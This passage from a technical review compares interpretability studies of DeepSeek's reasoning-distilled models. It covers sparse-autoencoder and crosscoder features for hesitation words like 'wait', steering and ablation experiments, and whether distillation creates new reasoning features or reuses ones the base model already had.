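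$$M - M_{f_i=0} \;\approx\; f_i\,\left(d_i^{D}\cdot\nabla_{a} M\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{a} M$ describes how the probability responds to small changes in the activation vector. Its dot product with the decoder vector gives the effect of one unit of the feature. If a feature has an activation of 4 and each unit adds 0.02 to the probability, removing it should lower the probability of "wait" by about 8 percentage points. Computing the gradient once gives the scores for all features.

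This method selects features by their estimated effect before the word "wait" appears, regardless of their NRN, and it can find features that make the word less likely. Troitskii and colleagues kept the 50 strongest promoters and 50 strongest suppressors. The promoters fire mostly on "wait" and "But". The suppressors fire where the model restarts or wraps up its reasoning, for example on the full stop at the end of a line of reasoning.

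Many features in both lists were shared between the two models. No promoters were exclusive to the base model, and more suppressors than promoters were exclusive to the distilled model. Troitskii and colleagues infer that reasoning training leads the model to use many features to suppress "wait" as well as to produce it. The L1 penalty may have inflated the number of features classified as exclusive, but the list of suppressors does not depend on that classification.

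### Steering the promoters and suppressors

The researchers steered with all 100 features on one problem, which asks for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Starting just before the model's first "wait", they generated up to 200 tokens at each of ten strengths, five positive and five negative. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as the model's activation vector at that token, so at the highest strength, 1.5, it is one and a half times as long.

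Adding suppressors delayed the next "wait" considerably, as expected. Adding promoters should have made it come sooner but delayed it slightly, which Troitskii and colleagues attributed to steering too strongly. Many promoters, when added, quickly reduced the output to "wait wait wait", and subtracting them made the word disappear. The researchers suspect that these features only contribute to producing the word, and are unsure whether they can trigger any particular pattern of reasoning.

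The suppressors had more varied effects. Adding feature 744 made the model write that it should go back to the beginning and try another approach. Adding feature 188 produced expressions of uncertainty, and soon "I don't know" appeared in almost every clause. Adding feature 25929 led the model to conclude, while subtracting it produced a question about whether three primes could work without using 2. So a feature that lowers the probability of "wait" can still produce text about starting over, which a researcher counting hesitation tokens would miss.

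Even so, much of the steered text mentions the behaviour without carrying it out. Under feature 744, the output contained several proposals to try another prime but hardly any attempt to do so. Reversing feature 25929 gave a better example of reconsideration, because the output included a specific, relevant question about the problem.

Troitskii and colleagues then measured the effect on accuracy. They sampled 100 MATH-500 problems for which the model's original solution contained "wait"; 81 of those solutions were correct. They steered with one feature at a time at strength 1.5, but only for the first 100 tokens, because steering the whole solution degraded the text. GPT-5-nano also scored each output from 1 to 100 on how well it matched the intended behaviour.

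| Feature added | Role | Behaviour on the prime-number problem | Accuracy | Median length | Match score |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 81% | – | – |
| 188 | Suppressor | Expressing uncertainty | 84% | +28% | 83 |
| 744 | Suppressor | Restarting | 81% | +39% | 58 |
| 25929 | Suppressor | Concluding | 79% | +21% | 31 |
| 31748 | Promoter | Recalling unrelated facts | 61% | +45% | 36 |

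With 100 problems, chance alone shifts an accuracy figure by about 4 percentage points, so the three suppressors had no detectable effect. The 20-point fall under feature 31748 is too large to be explained by chance. On the prime-number problem, this feature made the model hesitate unproductively. It wrote "Wait" and then turned to a made-up class of numbers and the latest news.

All four features made the solutions longer, including 25929, which had led the model to conclude on the prime-number problem. Its low match score also suggests that it does not reliably have that effect, although Troitskii and colleagues think the judge scored too harshly. The solutions may be longer because a vector this large disturbs the opening and the model needs extra text to recover, regardless of what the feature represents. The researchers report no comparison with random vectors of the same size, which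 could separate this general disturbance from the effect of each feature.

Kim and colleagues saw a more extreme version when they took students trained on short answers and added the shared group of directions from the students trained on long reasoning, at twice its original weight. Reflective words appeared early in the answers, but most answers then fell into loops. Before the change, the students finished between 83% and 95% of their answers, depending on the teacher. Afterwards, they finished 13.5% with the teacher based on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and about 0.1% with the other two.

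## What other methods find in the same kind of model

The crosscoder experiments don't show whether distillation created the reasoning features or repurposed something the base model already had. They also don't show whether the features track reflection and verification or only the words that usually accompany them. Several groups have since studied both questions in DeepSeek's distilled models using other tools.

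### Features that appear only after distillation

The strongest evidence for new features comes from Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model that Troitskii and colleagues also used. To find reasoning features, they chose ten words typical of R1's traces and ranked features by how much of their activation falls near those words, favouring features that respond to several of them. They then read examples for the top 200 features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

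To find out where these 46 features came from, they trained another autoencoder on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, using general text. They then continued training it after switching to reasoning traces, to the distilled model, or to one and then the other. They counted a feature as present if any feature in the new dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

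| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---:|
| Base | General | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | 4% |
| Distilled | General | 0% |
| Distilled | Reasoning traces | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of the switches |

The second and fourth rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same text and differ only in the model. Absence from a dictionary is weak evidence. The 46 features came from the distilled model, yet none turned up when that model processed general text (third row), and the method missed at least 40% of them even with the right model and text. Also, a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so a base feature that distillation had rotated further than that would count as new, a problem Galichin and colleagues acknowledge.

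They also steered the distilled model with these features. The best feature raised majority-vote accuracy over four attempts on MATH-500 from 93.2% to 95.4%. A different feature lengthened traces the most, by 20.5%. The feature with the biggest gain on AIME 2024 (from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30) made traces slightly shorter, so accuracy gains did not always come from longer traces.

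These figures describe the best features, which the researchers picked using MATH-500 itself. In that first screening, nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. Still, this is better evidence of useful reasoning than Baek and Tegmark's steering examples, which did not include accuracy figures.

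### A direction the base model already has

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the same two Llama models and found evidence for reuse. They looked at backtracking, where a model leaves a line of reasoning or a candidate answer to try something else. GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences in 300 of the distilled model's traces. The researchers then ran both models on the traces and computed a steering vector from each:

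$$v = \text{mean activation just before backtracking} \;-\; \text{mean activation overall}$$

"Just before" means roughly 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, so the vector comes from a point before the model writes "Wait".

At layer 10, the vector computed from the base model's activations worked on the distilled model almost as well as the distilled model's own vector. Adding either one made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

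The layer-10 vector also does not work by directly promoting the word "wait". Ward and colleagues compared it with the directions that raise the logits of "wait" and "but" at the model's output and found no significant positive overlap. Vectors from later layers did promote these words directly, but they steered less effectively. The control vectors, which were random noise and vectors for other reasoning steps such as deduction, all had smaller effects. Noise alone still made "Wait" noticeably more common, so disruption may account for part of the result.

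The direction is only one part of whatever causes backtracking. It is present in much of the text, often with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues studied a single pair of models and present their result as an existence proof that base models have representations related to reasoning.

*From Emergence to Control* (2025) similarly reports that a pretrained model's activations clearly separated reflective contexts from others, even though the model rarely wrote reflections. This weakens one of Baek and Tegmark's arguments, that a base model which rarely corrects itself is unlikely to have a feature for self-reflection.

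### An old representation with a new use

Both results can be true. The base model could have a signal at layer 10 that tends to rise before a change of course, but later layers that don't use it to affect the word "Wait". Distillation could leave the signal unchanged and train the later layers to respond to it. For example, if the signal has a strength of 2, and the later layers multiply it by 0 in the base model and by 1.5 in the distilled model, it adds 0 to the logit of "Wait" in the base model and 3 in the distilled model. Strengthening the signal would then cause backtracking only in the distilled model, as Ward's group observed.

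The layers that had learned to respond to the layer 10 signal would also produce activation patterns that the base model lacks. An autoencoder at layer 19 could pick these up as new features, even though the base model already had that signal. Whether a feature counts as new also depends on the cutoff. With a similarity of 0.74, the two backtracking vectors would only just have passed the 0.7 threshold that Galichin's group used, and a slightly larger rotation would have made the same direction look new.

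### How far steering can take a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model to test whether it reuses abilities the base model already has. In the latest version of the paper, they conclude that reinforcement learning only teaches a model when to use its existing abilities, as the title suggests, but that distillation installs new mechanisms.

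They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the words the reasoning model would write next. The base model then solved problems by itself, except where the two models disagreed about the next token. There, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. If this combination closes most of the accuracy gap between the two models, the base model must already have had most of what it needed to solve the problems. The table shows some results on MATH-500.

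| Base model | Reasoning model | Base accuracy | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
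| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |

The models in the last two rows share a base, so the difference between the rows is hard to attribute to it. The last model was trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report that steering closed about 76% of the gap across three mathematics tests for models trained with reinforcement learning, and 11% for distilled models. The 11% figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four distilled models alone average about 8%.

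In this study, a mechanism is something that produces a behaviour when activated in the base model. Ward's direction would not qualify because it triggers no backtracking there, so the low recovery for the Llama pair does not contradict Ward's result. The base model can represent something relevant without being able to use it to produce the behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their vectors may not have captured well what distillation changed.

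Baek and Tegmark compared the pairs in the first and third rows. Steering recovered more at 14B than at 1.5B. Venhoff and colleagues take this as a sign that larger base models can already do more of the reasoning steps. Baek and Tegmark's higher average NRN at 14B had suggested the opposite, that larger distilled models have more features of their own.

Training a distilled model further seems to add little. In three experiments, Yu and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B write its own solutions while a teacher model scored every token. Their crosscoders found no new features, and the firing rates of over 98% of the frequently used features changed by less than 20%. With one teacher, a "Wait" feature fired 35% less often. These experiments began after DeepSeek's distillation, so they can't show what that distillation changed, but they fit the idea that a model learning from its own text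 mostly reuses what it already has.

### Isolating what distillation changed in the 7B model

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied the same 7B pair as Baek and Tegmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their method models the change between the two directly. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. A transcoder adapter is a small sparse network *T* that learns to make up the difference between the two models' MLPs:

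$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{distilled}}(x)$$

The researchers replaced the distilled model's MLPs with the base model's MLPs plus the adapters. The adapters have 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, or about 229,000 in total. Every feature represents computation that fine-tuning added, so the researchers don't need an NRN to decide which features belong to the distilled model. However, a feature may activate on something the base model already represented.

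The rebuilt model writes solutions about as long as the distilled model's and typically recovers 50% to 90% of the accuracy that distillation added. Its most likely next token differs from the distilled model's in about 9% to 14% of cases, depending on how sparse the adapters are, compared with 39% for the base model.

GPT-5-mini classified a sample of 7,000 features using the passages that activate them and the words they promote. About 48% concerned general language and 37% mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% related to reasoning behaviour, a category that included doubt, self-correction and phrases for checking work. Hu and colleagues infer that distillation may have added more subject knowledge than reasoning mechanisms, though they call the count a rough measure. The instructions to GPT-5-mini placed words like "therefore" under general language, so most of the deduction features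 that Baek and Tegmark searched for would not have counted as reasoning.

### What makes the model write "wait"

The 7B model offers the best evidence on whether hesitation follows from a check. In one example, the rebuilt model had to add up all the number bases that satisfy a divisibility condition. After about 1,100 tokens it correctly concluded that the bases were 21 and 49, which sum to 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait".

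Hu and colleagues traced that prediction back through the adapters with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature and each earlier token contributed. Most of the contribution came from features that directly promote hesitation tokens. These features depended partly on a second group of features that fires only on formatting tokens in the prompt. The rest of their input came mostly from the base model's representations, which supports Ward's account of reuse. Earlier hesitation tokens in the trace also contributed to the prediction.

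The proposed answer, 70, made no meaningful contribution, and no adapter feature in the graph performed verification or expressed uncertainty. Graphs from other cases looked similar, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model. This suggests that the model often writes "Wait" because R1 would typically write it there, not because it has found reason to doubt its answer.

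To test this explanation, the researchers selected 4,812 features that strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that activate on the prompt's formatting. These 5,623 features are 2.4% of the total.

| Change to the adapters | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---:|
| Full set of features | 5.5 |
| Hesitation features removed | 1.5 |
| Hesitation and formatting features removed | 0.5 |
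| No features at all | Near 0 |
| Only formatting features | 0.2 |
| Only hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Only hesitation and formatting features | 8.2 |

The drop after removal is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen most of these features for promoting hesitation tokens. The last row is more informative because it shows that the two groups together are enough to produce the behaviour. Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Baek and Tegmark's ablation lacked this kind of control.

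Removing both groups also more than halved solution length on each benchmark. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH-500, AMC 2023 (another mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. That test has only 30 problems, which the model attempted ten times each, so the fall could be partly chance. However, the problems are also hard, and reconsidering an answer might matter on them. Partly suppressing the same features in the original distilled model shortened its solutions and slightly reduced its accuracy.

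Most of the hesitation tokens therefore seem unnecessary for reaching the right answer. The model may still verify results without announcing it, as in Baek and Tegmark's binary string example, and such checks could have survived the removal. The adapters also capture only the changes in the MLPs, so a check that depends on changed attention would not show up as a feature. With base MLPs and no adapters, the model wrote short answers and hardly ever hesitated, so the changes outside the MLPs were not enough to produce frequent hesitation by themselves. They could still contribute to verification once the adapters are in place.

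### Setting off reasoning features with inserted words

A more direct way to tell whether a feature detects reasoning or only certain words is to put those words in text that contains no reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for several models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For that model they used the layer-19 autoencoder that Galichin's group had trained.

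They define a genuine reasoning feature strictly. The feature must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on ordinary text merely because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, and its activation must stay about the same when someone rewords the reasoning.

There is a theoretical reason to expect few such features. A word like "wait" is the same in every trace, while the reasoning around it varies, and a sparsity penalty favours whatever stays the same. Suppose the cue has strength 1 along one direction, and the varying part has the same total energy (squared length) on average but is spread evenly over 100 directions, about 0.1 in each. With a penalty strength of 0.4, the L1 objective shrinks every coordinate by 0.2 and sets those smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue survives at 0.8, keeping 64% of its energy, while the varying part keeps only about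 1%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations. This example is deliberately simple, but the penalty in an L1 crosscoder like Baek and Tegmark's creates the same kind of bias.

For each model, layer and reasoning dataset, the researchers took the 100 features whose activation best separated reasoning from general web text. They found the tokens that most strongly activate each feature, inserted a few into web text, and measured the rise in the feature's average activation in standard deviations. A rise of at least 0.8 counted as strong, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as weak. Across the main experiments, 45% to 90% of the features showed at least a weak effect.

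Gemini 3 Pro ran another test on features with no clear effect. For each one, it guessed what the feature detects, then wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning meant not to activate it. After up to ten rounds per feature, it judged none of the 248 to be genuine reasoning features.

| Reasoning dataset | Strong effect | Medium | Weak | None | Tested further | Judged genuine |
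|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| s1K-1.1 (mathematics) | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 | 20 | 0 |
| General Inquiry (mixed subjects) | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 | 20 | 0 |

The share of features that count as mainly word detectors depends on how strong a response is required. On the mixed-subject data, 59 of the 100 features responded to inserted words, but only 25 responded strongly. Each feature was also classified by whichever way of inserting tokens had the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely. In the second test, Gemini rejected 19 of the 20 features with high confidence on the mixed-subject data, but only 14 of the 20 on the mathematics data.

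Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations on reasoning text and other text. A feature could respond to both a word and the reasoning around it, or a model could spread its representation of reasoning over many features. Their results don't rule out either possibility, and neither would meet their definition. They also did not test Baek and Tegmark's crosscoder features. Inserting "Wait" and "But" into ordinary text would be an easy first test of the self-reflection feature.

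Verification can also outlast the hesitation tokens. This happened in some of the small students from which Kim and colleagues removed the shared group of directions. After the removal, one student, OLMo-2-1B, kept 59% of the extra verification it had learned from one DeepSeek teacher and 90% of what it had learned from the other.
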